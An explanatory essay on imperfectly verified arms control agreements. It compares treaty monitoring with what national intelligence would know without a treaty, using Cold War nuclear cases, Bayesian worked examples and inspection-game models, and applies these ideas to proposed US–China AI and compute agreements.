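# Imperfectly verified agreements and what national intelligence would know without them

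## What an agreement's monitoring should be compared with

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit or give up particular weapons or military activities. The best-known examples are the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) capped their nuclear missiles, and some researchers now propose similar agreements for advanced AI. Each party wants to know whether the others are complying, but no known method of checking catches every violation. A government that signs therefore accepts that a determined rival could hide some cheating. If it declines, it has to rely on its own intelligence services for whatever it learns about the rival's programme.

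An agreement's monitoring should be compared with the no-agreement baseline, which is what a state would know about a rival's programme from its own intelligence if no agreement existed. Critics of a treaty tend to focus on the cheating that its monitoring would miss, but a government that declines to sign will miss things too. The dispute is over whether declarations, inspections and shared data add to that baseline or mainly help a cheating state hide its violations.

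### Where the information comes from

Much of what one great power knows about another's weapons is collected from a distance by satellites, radars, signals interception and seismic sensors. Negotiators called these methods "national technical means" but never defined the term, although all the checking depended on it. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observed that US and Soviet negotiators had, by contrast, defined radars and "new types" of missile in minute detail. Recruited agents, defectors and occasionally engineers who talk about their work supply some of the information that sensors cannot collect.

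Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, distinguishes monitoring that depends on a treaty from monitoring that countries would do anyway. The United States and Russia would run their satellites and listening posts without a treaty because they want the basic intelligence, but their inspectors work on each other's soil only under one.

An agreement with cooperative monitoring usually starts from declarations, in which a state formally reports the sites, equipment or activities that the agreement covers. The United States and Russia had exchanged over 3,000 notifications under New START, their nuclear treaty that entered into force in 2011, by the time Ifft described the system in a paper for the Deep Cuts arms control project. Routine inspections then check the declarations. New START allowed each side up to ten a year at sites with deployed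 weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects, whether or not anyone has declared it. Negotiators fight hardest over these inspections because a party that gains the right to inspect any site must also open its own. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that both numbers reflected how much doubt and spying each government would tolerate, rather than seismological expertise. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed inspectors.

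Agreements also let a state's own satellites see more. In their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites, and not to hide forces from them. The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned withholding telemetry where this would impede verification. Telemetry is the data that a missile transmits in a flight test. Under START, the 1991 treaty, each side left its telemetry readable, handed over tapes, and displayed eliminated weapons long enough for the other side's satellites to record them. These provisions make it harder to estimate what a state would know without an agreement, because it would lose the inspectors and its satellites would also see less.

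Monitoring is collecting and analysing information about what another state is doing, while verification is judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. Woolf describes the last step of verification as essentially political, because someone in office decides whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation. A state can monitor extensively and still be unable to verify compliance. When the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002, START inspections were still running, but the new treaty contained no agreed definition of the warheads it limited. Each side announced which warheads it was counting, and neither could confirm the other's figure.

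### Three standards

The strictest test would require monitoring to catch every violation. Hardly anybody defends this as a principle. Woolf writes that no treaty is "100% verifiable", and a critic of New START conceded the same when speaking at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (*Verification and the New START Treaty*). For that speaker, the real question is whether verification is good enough given the risks.

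Even so, the standard of perfect detection comes in indirectly. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, which muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physics was real, but how far it would help a cheater depended on guesses about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban could choose the guess most favorable to a cheater each time and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as grounds for rejecting the ban.

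Effective verification requires only detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. US officials in the 1970s called much the same standard "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration thought this too lax, because the Soviet Union might break a treaty in ways that harmed the United States politically without changing the military balance, so it introduced "effective" as the stricter term.

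Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set out the lasting standard for verification at the National Press Club in Washington on 15 December 1987. He was defending that year's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of US and Soviet missiles. The State Department's printed text is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze said the aim was to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way" and, if it had, to detect this "in time to respond as necessary". Later writers usually quote a longer version, in which the response would "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, attributes those words to Nitze without giving the occasion. Ford also reports that James Baker, as secretary of state, later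 added a duty to detect "patterns of marginal violations", which brought back the political concern that Nitze's wording had left out.

Nitze acknowledged that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere. Only "anytime, anywhere" inspections with no right of refusal would offer hope of a guarantee against this, and he did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right in the United States. He argued that monitors did not have to find a hidden missile because it would be of little use. The Soviets could not test it, train troops to fire it or maintain the bases it needed without the United States noticing.

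This standard is more demanding when smaller violations count as significant. In discussing a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material, Ford pointed out that if China had 200 to 300 warheads, secretly making material for another 30 would not overturn the strategic balance. For a country with no nuclear weapons, one bomb's worth of material matters a great deal. In a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, even the first hidden one would be significant.

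The remaining standard is improvement on the no-agreement baseline. It compares a government's chance of discovering a worrying activity with the agreement in force to its chance without the agreement. The comparison uses both the detection probability, which is the chance that monitoring raises an alarm in a given period if the monitored state is cheating, and the false alarm rate, which is the chance that it raises one in the same period if the state is not. An agreement improves on the baseline if it increases the detection probability without a matching increase in the false alarm rate, or lowers the false alarm rate without lowering the detection probability.

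Sceptics of arms control sometimes also compare a treaty's monitoring with what would be known without it. In November 2009, as START was about to expire, Senator Jon Kyl, who later voted against its successor, warned that the United States would "lose a significant source of information" about Russian forces (quoted in Woolf). A speaker at a U.S. House hearing in the 116th Congress (2019–2020) argued that violations of the INF Treaty were easier to expose and reverse inside the treaty than without it.

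The INF Treaty gave the United States more information than its own intelligence could have gathered without the treaty, though detection was still imperfect. Nitze, the treaty's chief defender, admitted that it could not guarantee against a hidden missile. But satellites could have done only part of what it let American inspectors do: count Soviet missiles, watch their destruction, return to the old bases at short notice and monitor the output of the plant that had assembled the SS-20, the missile that worried NATO most.

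An agreement can meet either standard without meeting the other. The 1963 test ban met the effectiveness standard because national technical means could already detect the explosions it covered, but it added almost nothing to the baseline because it had no provision for collecting more information. Under another agreement, inspectors might teach a government a good deal about a rival and still be unable to promise to catch a significant violation in time. An improvement on the baseline is not enough reason to sign, since a party also restrains itself and lets the other side monitor it, and these disadvantages may outweigh what it learns.

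Another argument against agreements is that they give states more reason to hide what they do. Without a test ban, a state would test openly and seismographs would record it, but a ban gives it a motive to muffle its tests in an underground cavity. Woolf replies that hiding costs money and may leave the cheater with a weapon it trusts less. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on the technology.

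### The cover objection

The most serious objection to the baseline argument is that an agreement can leave a government knowing less than it would have known without one. According to this cover objection, an agreement helps a cheater by making its activity look legitimate or by making the other side less vigilant.

Much dangerous technology has lawful uses. A fermenter, in an example that Daley takes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. If an agreement permits the lawful uses, a cheater can build most of what it needs openly, declare it, invite inspectors in, and hide only the last step. Analysts who once treated such a plant as a warning sign now have to treat it as a declared facility. If they raised an alarm at every one, there would be so many false alarms that their warnings would be worthless, so they wait for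 stronger evidence and are less likely to detect cheating.

Membership also brings respectability. A state that has signed, filed its declarations and passed its inspections can answer an accusation by pointing to that record. The accuser then has to persuade other governments that the record is misleading, often without revealing how it knows. A clean record can also protect trade. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, mentions a European Union requirement that member states prohibit trade with countries in violation of their obligations, which implies that a cheater can keep trading until it is formally found in violation.

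Meanwhile the other side becomes less watchful. The same article, by an author who evidently has experience of US verification work, coins the phrase "feel-good verification" for inspections with almost no chance of finding anything. They persuade people that the problem has gone away, and governments then neglect the tools that might have reduced the threat. Worse, a state that sees how little the inspectors can find may start cheating. Ford similarly feared that the ban on nuclear material could become an "empty shell" that only appeared to meet a security need.

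Finally, the agreement binds only the honest party. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, from the Cold War debate, listed Soviet breaches that monitoring had detected but not deterred, including a missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk that the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited. According to Woolf, many analysts of the time thought the United States would lack the means or the will to answer a violation even if it found one. The later history of Nitze's own treaty gives them some support. Its inspections ended in May 2001, as its terms provided. The United States became aware of a Russian violation after 2010, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), but stayed in the treaty until August 2019. The article blames the lack of inspections, so defenders of monitoring can also cite the case. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has expressed a similar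 worry about AI. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

The objection that such an agreement lowers a government's guard and restrains only the honest party was prominent in the US Senate's debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Most of it is a claim that a government would know less with the agreement than without it. That is a much better argument than complaining that some cheating would go undetected, because it compares the agreement with what the government would know otherwise. The complaint about the honest party is separate. It concerns the disadvantages of restraint, and it could be right even where inspections teach a government a great deal. Critics still have to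 show how an agreement would lower a government's guard, since governments keep their satellites running regardless. Budgets, analysts' attention or political willingness to hear bad news would have to change.

### Where AI stands

AI is the most current case, and so far there is no monitoring to assess. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in late September 2026, the White House announced a regular US–China dialogue on AI (which the administration calls "super intelligence") and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring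 large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A working channel would produce something like declarations, but only of accidents that a government chose to report.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should go ahead without one, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their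 content, timing or application. TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would check compliance with the human-control pledge. Compliance would be hard to check from outside, since satellites cannot see a human approving a decision inside a command post. In early December a commentary in the Chinese state press, Global Times' *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, was still suggesting model safety testing and joint work against cybercrime as places to begin.

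AI agreements with monitoring exist only as proposals. Daley examines a deliberately demanding one, in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Data centres and their power supplies are large and visible, which helps both inspectors and foreign intelligence services. But the same cluster of chips can serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes, so seeing the building reveals little about what runs inside it. A covert AI project, which a state hides from the other parties, could run in a declared data centre as well as in a secret one.

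## Calculating what declarations and inspections add

Comparing an agreement with the no-agreement baseline takes only basic probability theory and some numbers to put into it. Nobody has reliable numbers for a hidden weapons programme or a covert AI project, so those in the following example are illustrative. The example shows how much cover an agreement would have to give a cheater before the other side ended up worse informed than it would be without one.

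### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is running a covert project. Its own intelligence has a 40% chance each year of detecting such a project and a 10% false alarm rate. After a year with no alarm, the government wants to know how likely it is that the project exists.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 rivals in the same position, 200 have a covert project and 800 do not. Over the year, intelligence analysts raise an alarm about 80 of the 200 cheaters and 80 of the 800 honest rivals. That leaves 120 cheaters and 720 honest rivals with no alarm, so the chance that a rival is cheating after a year without an alarm is 120/840, or 14.3%.

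Suppose the government signs an agreement whose declarations and inspections raise the detection probability to 60% and cut the false alarm rate to 5%. Analysts now miss 80 cheaters, and 760 honest rivals have a quiet year. The chance that a rival is cheating after a quiet year falls to 80/840, or 9.5%.

Critics who raise the cover objection expect an agreement to make cheating harder to detect instead, because it makes a covert project look respectable. Suppose the detection probability drops to 30% and false alarms stay at 5%. Analysts then miss 140 cheaters, and the chance of cheating after a quiet year is 140/900, or 15.6%. In that case, the government has less reason to relax than it had without inspectors on the rival's territory.

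The agreement also changes the probability that an alarm is correct. Without an agreement, 80 of the 160 alarms concern real cheaters, or 50%. If the agreement works, 120 of 160 do, or 75%. If it gives cover, 60 of 100 do, or 60%.

| | Detection probability | False alarm rate | Chance of cheating after a quiet year | Chance of cheating after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 40% | 10% | 14.3% | 50% |
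| Agreement that works | 60% | 5% | 9.5% | 75% |
| Agreement that gives cover | 30% | 5% | 15.6% | 60% |

Even the agreement that gives cover has an advantage, because the government can trust each alarm more, though it gets fewer of them. Whether that suits the government depends on how it would respond. A government that will retaliate only if cheating is at least 55% likely could never retaliate without the agreement, because an alarm raises the likelihood only to 50%. With the agreement, an alarm raises it to 60%, so the government can act. Without the agreement, a government that will relax only if the likelihood is below 15% can do so after a quiet year, but with the agreement a quiet year never lowers the likelihood enough.

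The break-even point is easier to find using odds. Write *p* for the prior, meaning the government's estimate before the year's evidence comes in, *d* for the detection probability and *f* for the false alarm rate. After a quiet year, the odds of cheating are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The second fraction is the share of cheaters that analysts miss divided by the share of honest rivals that they correctly do not flag. Without an agreement, it is 0.6/0.9, or 0.667. With an agreement and false alarms at 5%, the fraction is the same when 1 − *d* = 0.667 × 0.95 = 0.633, so the break-even detection probability *d* is 36.7%. This is slightly below the original 40% because fewer false alarms give honest rivals more quiet years. Below 36.7%, a quiet year reassures the government less than it would without an agreement.

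The break-even point does not depend on the prior, so two officials who disagree about how likely the rival is to cheat should still agree on 36.7%, as long as they both think that signing the agreement does not change that likelihood.

The gaps widen with more quiet years. After three in a row, the chance of cheating is 6.9% without an agreement, 1.8% with the agreement that works and 9.1% with the one that gives cover. These figures treat each year as an independent chance of detection, which is optimistic. A project that escapes notice in its first year because it is under a mountain will probably escape in its second for the same reason.

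### Where the extra detection would come from

To raise detection from 40% to 60%, declarations and inspections have to catch one in three of the projects that intelligence alone would miss. To halve the false alarm rate, they have to clear half of the honest rivals who would otherwise look guilty. They can do this without replacing national technical means, which, according to Woolf, supplied most of the information that the United States and Russia needed.

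The first gain comes from the list of declared sites. Once a state has listed every place where it keeps a controlled item, finding the item anywhere else is evidence of a violation, whatever the state was doing with it. For example, Article IV of New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed non-deployed missiles only at certain kinds of facility, such as storage and repair sites, or in transit for no more than 30 days. An analyst who found that one had spent two months in an undeclared warehouse would not have needed to work out what it was for.

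A draft AI agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, applies the same idea to chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under this rule, nobody would have to work out what an unlisted cluster was running.

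The rule works only if honest owners register. Suppose a country has 10,000 lawful clusters and one secret one, and 1% of the lawful owners forget to declare theirs. Inspectors would then have to sort through a hundred innocent undeclared clusters along with the secret one. Somebody also has to find the undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an older International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system as the main failure among nuclear inspection systems. Its designers had concentrated on declared facilities, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in every case the weapons programme came to light or ended before it produced a bomb.

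Declarations are also useful because the other side can compare them with intelligence it already holds. A cheater has to decide what to leave out without knowing what the satellites have photographed. If the other side already knows about one in three of its sites and the cheater omits three at random, the chance that all three are unknown to the other side is about 30% (two thirds cubed). If the other side does know about an omitted site, it has evidence of a false statement as well as a suspicious building. The comparison is less useful against a state that knows which of its sites are invisible from space, since it will omit only those.

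Under New START the comparison was continuous. Article VII created a shared database that each side had to keep up to date, and inspectors could check it at bases and other listed or formerly listed facilities. If a satellite found a missile at a site that had never been listed, inspectors had no right to go there.

Where inspectors do have that right, intelligence helps them choose where to use it. Suppose that a covert project could be in any of 1,000 buildings, and that inspectors can visit 20 a year and would recognise the project if they walked in. Choosing buildings at random gives them a 2% chance of finding it in a year. If intelligence officers can narrow the search to 50 buildings, with an 80% chance that the right one is among them, the inspectors' chance rises to 32%, almost the one in three that the worked example needs. A tip too weak to justify an accusation can therefore still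 be very useful if inspectors can follow it up with a visit. Visits to the wrong buildings also help, because they clear honest owners.

The IAEA works partly in this way. According to Baker, it combines voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with its own limited information, then investigates suspect sites. These visits are far more common in countries that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an extra set of rules that makes them politically easier to arrange.

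Some states dislike this arrangement. In the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, some governments argued that no state should be allowed to request an inspection based on national intelligence, because the few states with good satellites would use them selectively. The United States refused to accept this. According to *Article IV*, an official American analysis of the treaty's verification rules, a state may base a request on data from the international sensor network, on its own national technical means or on both.

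A government that has the right to request an inspection may not use it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. For AI, they propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

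### Clauses that protect intelligence

An agreement can also raise the detection probability without inspections if the parties promise, as in 1972, not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide forces from them. In Article X of New START, each party undertook "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party" and "not to use concealment measures that impede verification" by those means. The ban on concealment extended to test ranges, where neither side could hide which missile went with which launcher. It did not apply to the usual cover and concealment at missile bases, or to shelters that protected weapons from the weather.

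The test-ban treaty has a similar provision. According to the American analysis, it forbids a state to "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere with" another's technical means, but leaves each state free to protect sensitive sites unrelated to nuclear testing.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted these clauses at a research event in April 2026, using Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. In 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, they found 10 clauses against interference and 7 against concealment, and reported that all 17 were in bilateral treaties. That last claim looks wrong, because the test-ban treaty, which is open to every state, forbids interference, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed, forbids both. The counts are probably minimums.

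Scores of verification intensity can undervalue such clauses. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. START came first with 58.7, followed by New START, which the two governments have since failed to renew, with 56.8. The treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed got 13.8. The scoring gives more weight to the number of inspection mechanisms and the depth of access than to provisions on national technical means, on the grounds that these provisions do not verify anything directly. If national technical means supply most of the information, as Woolf says, then a clause that keeps them working may add more to detection than several extra inspections. The score measures what a treaty permits on paper, so nobody can convert it into a detection probability.

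A clause banning concealment is useful when the other side can see that a state is hiding something but not what it is hiding. If a state jams a satellite or encrypts the data from a missile test, the other side notices at once, and the clause lets it complain about the jamming or encryption without first proving what lay behind it. Without the clause, the state would have done nothing illegal. The clause helps less when the concealment itself goes unnoticed, as with a tunnel that no satellite has spotted, because a cheater could ignore it.

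How much evidence a treaty adds depends partly on its wording. *New START*, a Heritage Foundation attack on the treaty of that name, quotes the State Department's 1991 summary of the original START, which prohibited "any practice that denies full access to telemetric information". New START required only that the two sides exchange telemetry by mutual agreement and in equal amounts. Refusing to share more than the agreed amount was therefore no longer a violation, and the critics had a point that the United States had given up a source of evidence.

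### When more information can do harm

In the version of the example where the agreement gives cover, the government has at least as many sources as before but detects less. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, first published in 1951, helps show what must happen for that to be possible.

Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when one could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) explain in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that adding noise, usually called "garbling", can never improve the results of a rational person deciding alone.

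The agreement that works passes this test. Its government could discard 38 of every 100 alarms at random and invent an alarm in 7 of every 100 years without one. It would then have a detection probability of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the same as with no agreement. Because it can always return to its old position in this way, its best decision cannot be worse than before. Adding noise cannot turn the agreement that gives cover into the no-agreement baseline, or the baseline into that agreement, so one government might prefer that agreement and another might prefer having none.

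However, the fall in detection from 40% to 30% and the fall in false alarms from 10% to 5% could both result from analysts reading the same files but waiting for stronger evidence. The lower detection rate therefore does not prove that any information has been lost. To show that an agreement has made a government less informed, a critic would have to compare detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

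Suppose the rival behaves as it did before the agreement, and the government's intelligence agencies work as hard as they did then. The government then has all its old information plus the declarations and the inspectors' reports. It can ignore the new information if it is useless, so its best decision is at least as good as before. Anyone who claims the agreement does harm therefore has to say which assumption fails or identify a cost that this comparison leaves out.

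**Intelligence effort moves elsewhere.** A finance ministry might decide that inspectors can do some of the satellites' work and cut the satellite budget, a worry that comes up when legislators question intelligence agencies before ratification. Suppose that cuts in the example halve the probability that intelligence alone detects a project, from 40% to 20%. Inspections would then have to catch about 21% of the projects that the weakened agencies missed to reach the break-even point, and half of them to reach 60% detection overall. The agreement could survive quite a large cut, but only if its inspections were good at finding projects that intelligence had missed.

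**Politicians discount warnings.** Blackwell's theorem assumes the best available decision, which officials do not always make. A minister who has staked a career on an agreement may dismiss alarms about it. Among the 1,000 imaginary rivals, alarms identify 120 cheaters under the agreement that works and 80 with no agreement. If officials dismissed more than a third of the alarms under the agreement, they would act against fewer cheaters than if they had no agreement and heeded every alarm. Better inspections would not solve this, although an alarm with a 75% chance of being right should be harder to dismiss than one with a 50% chance.

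**The rival learns about us.** The percentages in the example leave out what the other side's inspectors learn on their own visits. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal, and would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive data centres. Baker expects companies that use AI chips to fear that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. He thinks the problem is manageable if engineers can develop inspection methods that protect secrets, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But revealing the contents of a leading AI model would give away more than revealing the location of a base, because a rival could copy the model.

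**The rival adapts.** Blackwell's theorem assumes a person deciding alone, but an opponent who knows what the other side can see may change its behaviour. Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two manufacturers of the same product. To put numbers on their example, suppose that production costs nothing and that the price is 12 minus the total number of units the two firms make. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now let one firm choose first and the other watch. The leader makes 6 units, knowing that the follower will see this and that its best reply is to make only 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower 9, which is 7 less than the follower earned without the information. Promising to ignore what it saw would not help the follower, because the leader would not believe it. Similarly, a state might expand its declared and permitted programme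 to the limit, knowing that inspectors would report it and that the other side would have to plan around it.

This kind of loss cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that more information cannot hurt a player in such a game, even though the opponent reacts. Arms control negotiations are not usually zero-sum, because both governments expect to gain something from the agreement. But a critic who describes the rival as an enemy with no shared interests cannot consistently argue that extra information does harm. That critic has to argue that the agreement does something besides supply information, such as making activities lawful that used to look suspicious.

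The rival's reaction may or may not make things worse in models where a state chooses how much to cheat and how well to hide based on the monitoring it expects. In the example, if the agreement gives a good deal of cover but also deters enough cheating to lower the prior probability of cheating from 20% to 18%, the chance of cheating after a quiet year is 13.9%, slightly lower than with no agreement.

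## Models of a rival that adapts to monitoring

The simplest model of a rival that adapts is an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to cheat and the other tries to catch it. Suppose cheating is worth *b* to the rival if the other side misses it and costs the rival *c* if the other side catches it, while complying is worth nothing either way. If the total detection probability is *D*, cheating is worth (1 − *D*)*b* − *Dc* on average, which is positive only while

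$$D < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 7, the threshold is 30%. Suppose national intelligence alone detects cheating 25% of the time. Cheating is then worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 7 = 0.5, so the rival cheats. To reach the threshold, an independent inspection system would have to catch only 6.7% of the projects that intelligence misses, because 25% + (75% × 6.7%) = 30%. Inspectors could miss 14 of every 15 such projects and the rival would still gain nothing by cheating. This supports the baseline standard, because it shows that inspections can work despite a high miss rate. The result depends on intelligence already being close to the threshold. If intelligence detected only 5% of cheating, inspectors would have to catch 26% of the rest.

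An agreement may also raise *c*. A state that breaks a promise may lose trade or face sanctions, and the other side no longer has to keep its own limits. A state that arms secretly without having promised anything may face only countermeasures. If *c* falls to 3 without an agreement, the threshold rises to 50%, and intelligence at 25% is well below the level needed for deterrence.

Critics who raise the cover objection can use the same formula. The cost *c* applies only if the other side responds to what it detects. If officials attached to the agreement act on only half the violations analysts find, detection has to reach 60% to deter the rival, and inspectors would have to catch almost half of what intelligence misses. So the model can support either side, depending on whether the agreement makes punishment more or less likely.

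False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a rival that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If an honest rival loses *c* whenever it is wrongly accused, and false alarms occur at rate *f*, the threshold becomes (*b* + *fc*)/(*b* + *c*). This raises it from 30% to 33.5% with 5% false alarms, and to 37% with 10%. The agreement that gave cover in the earlier worked example, with 30% detection and 5% false alarms, would fall just short of the 33.5% threshold. That example's no-agreement baseline, with 40% detection, would also fall short if *c* were only 3 without an agreement, because the threshold would be 55%.

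These models assume that the rival knows its chance of being detected. A government that believes its tunnels are invisible will cheat whatever the true chance is. Inspectors may have an advantage here over satellites and agents, since the rival can see them at work.

### Using a fixed number of inspections

Inspectors usually have a limited number of visits and must decide when to use them. Using a visit on one suspicious event leaves fewer to deter later violations. According to Barry O'Neill, a political scientist who surveyed the research, game theorists took up the problem in the early 1960s, when Washington and Moscow were arguing over whether to allow seven inspections or three.

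Melvin Dresher's 1962 version gives the inspector a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the visits, and it cheats at most once. If a visit and a violation fall in the same period, the inspector always discovers the violation.

In a simple case, an inspector can make one visit in two months, and the gain from cheating and the penalty for being caught are both 1. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with probability one third and otherwise in the second. A rival that cheats in the first month then gains 1 with probability two thirds and loses 1 with probability one third, for an average gain of one third. A rival that waits can cheat safely in the second month if the visit has been used, which happens one third of the time, and otherwise has to comply, so its average gain is also one third. If the inspector were equally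 likely to visit in either month, waiting would average one half. The inspector therefore has to save the visit for the second month more often than not, because using it early leaves the rival free to cheat.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved a more general version in which the rival can cheat several times for different rewards. His formula can be used to compare the two governments' 1963 numbers, three and seven inspections. If a cheater can choose among 12 months, one violation is worth on average 0.55 of its full value with three inspections and 0.10 with seven. If the cheater can choose among 52 weeks, the figures are 0.89 and 0.74, so the four extra inspections reduce that value much less. Under the treaty being negotiated, seismographs would have helped inspectors choose where to go, but the inspector in Dresher's model gets no tips.

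In this model inspections can only reduce what a cheater gains. That supports the baseline standard, but only because the model assumes that visits never make a suspect site look respectable and never take money from the satellite budget. Dresher's game is also zero-sum, which *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in a book on verification theory, calls questionable. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, and in practice the inspected party nearly always complies.

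Michael Maschler dropped the zero-sum assumption in 1966 and let the inspector announce a randomised schedule and commit to it. The rival then complies as long as any inspections remain. In the two-month example, it would cheat only in the second month, and only if the inspector had already used the visit, which happens one time in three. If neither side could commit, the rival would cheat five times in nine. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies if it knows the procedure beforehand.

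O'Neill doubted that governments could keep such commitments. An inspector that has promised to accuse at a certain level of evidence may later reach that level, still think the other side is probably innocent, and prefer to say nothing and save the treaty. He thought anyone using the model should name the mechanism that would force the government to keep its promise. An agreement can supply one, for instance by fixing a quota of routine inspections or making certain findings trigger a visit automatically. A government without an agreement can hardly commit itself this way, because announcing where its spies will look would make them useless. If an agreement's rules bind the inspector, they deter some cheating that the same number of unannounced checks would not.

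Wittman (1989) described several "paradoxes of information" in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, one of which is that the better the verification technology, the less often governments will use it. A simple game suggests why. Suppose again that 30% detection is enough to deter the rival. If a visit finds half of the violations present, the inspector has to visit on 60% of occasions. If better equipment finds three quarters, visiting on 40% is enough. The rival also cheats less. If a visit lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and catching a violation raises it by 20, the rival can cheat 10% of the time with the old equipment before visits become worthwhile, and 6.7% with the new.

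Fewer inspections under an agreement are therefore not by themselves a sign that a government has become less vigilant. This conclusion assumes that the inspector pays for each visit and decides each time whether to make it. If a finance ministry cut the visits first and better equipment never arrived, critics would be right to see the cuts as a loss of vigilance.

### When better monitoring produces more doubt

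Eugene Rostow, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in 1981 that the Reagan administration would seek verification that kept ambiguous situations to a minimum. O'Neill (1991) responded in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* with a model in which a better verification system leaves a government less sure what an alarm means.

In O'Neill's game the rival knows how much it would gain from cheating, but the observing government knows only the range of possible gains. The rival decides whether to cheat. The government then decides whether to accuse based on its evidence, which in the main example is a single indicator that reads either "guilty" or "innocent". Each side does the best it can given what the other is likely to do.

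| | Old indicator | Better indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads "guilty" if the rival cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" if the rival complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the rival cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of cheating after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of cheating after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |

The threshold formula explains the fall in cheating. O'Neill assumes the rival's gain from cheating is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and sets the loss from an accusation at 1. With the old indicator, a cheater has a 32% chance of being accused, so cheating is worthwhile if the gain is above 0.47. With the better indicator, the chance is 47%, and cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is above 0.88.

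Because the government knows this, it starts out thinking the rival probably has not cheated. The new, better indicator also reads "guilty" for honest rivals 10% of the time, so after a "guilty" reading the odds that the rival cheated are exactly even, which is as ambiguous as evidence can be. By Rostow's test the new indicator is worse, although it cuts cheating by more than three quarters and makes an "innocent" reading far more reassuring.

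In the Bayesian example, a good agreement made alarms more trustworthy because the rival's chance of cheating stayed at 20%. In O'Neill's model, the rival responds to the monitoring, so effective monitoring can make alarms less trustworthy by deterring cheating. A government whose alarms become less trustworthy after it signs an agreement therefore cannot conclude that the agreement has made it less informed.

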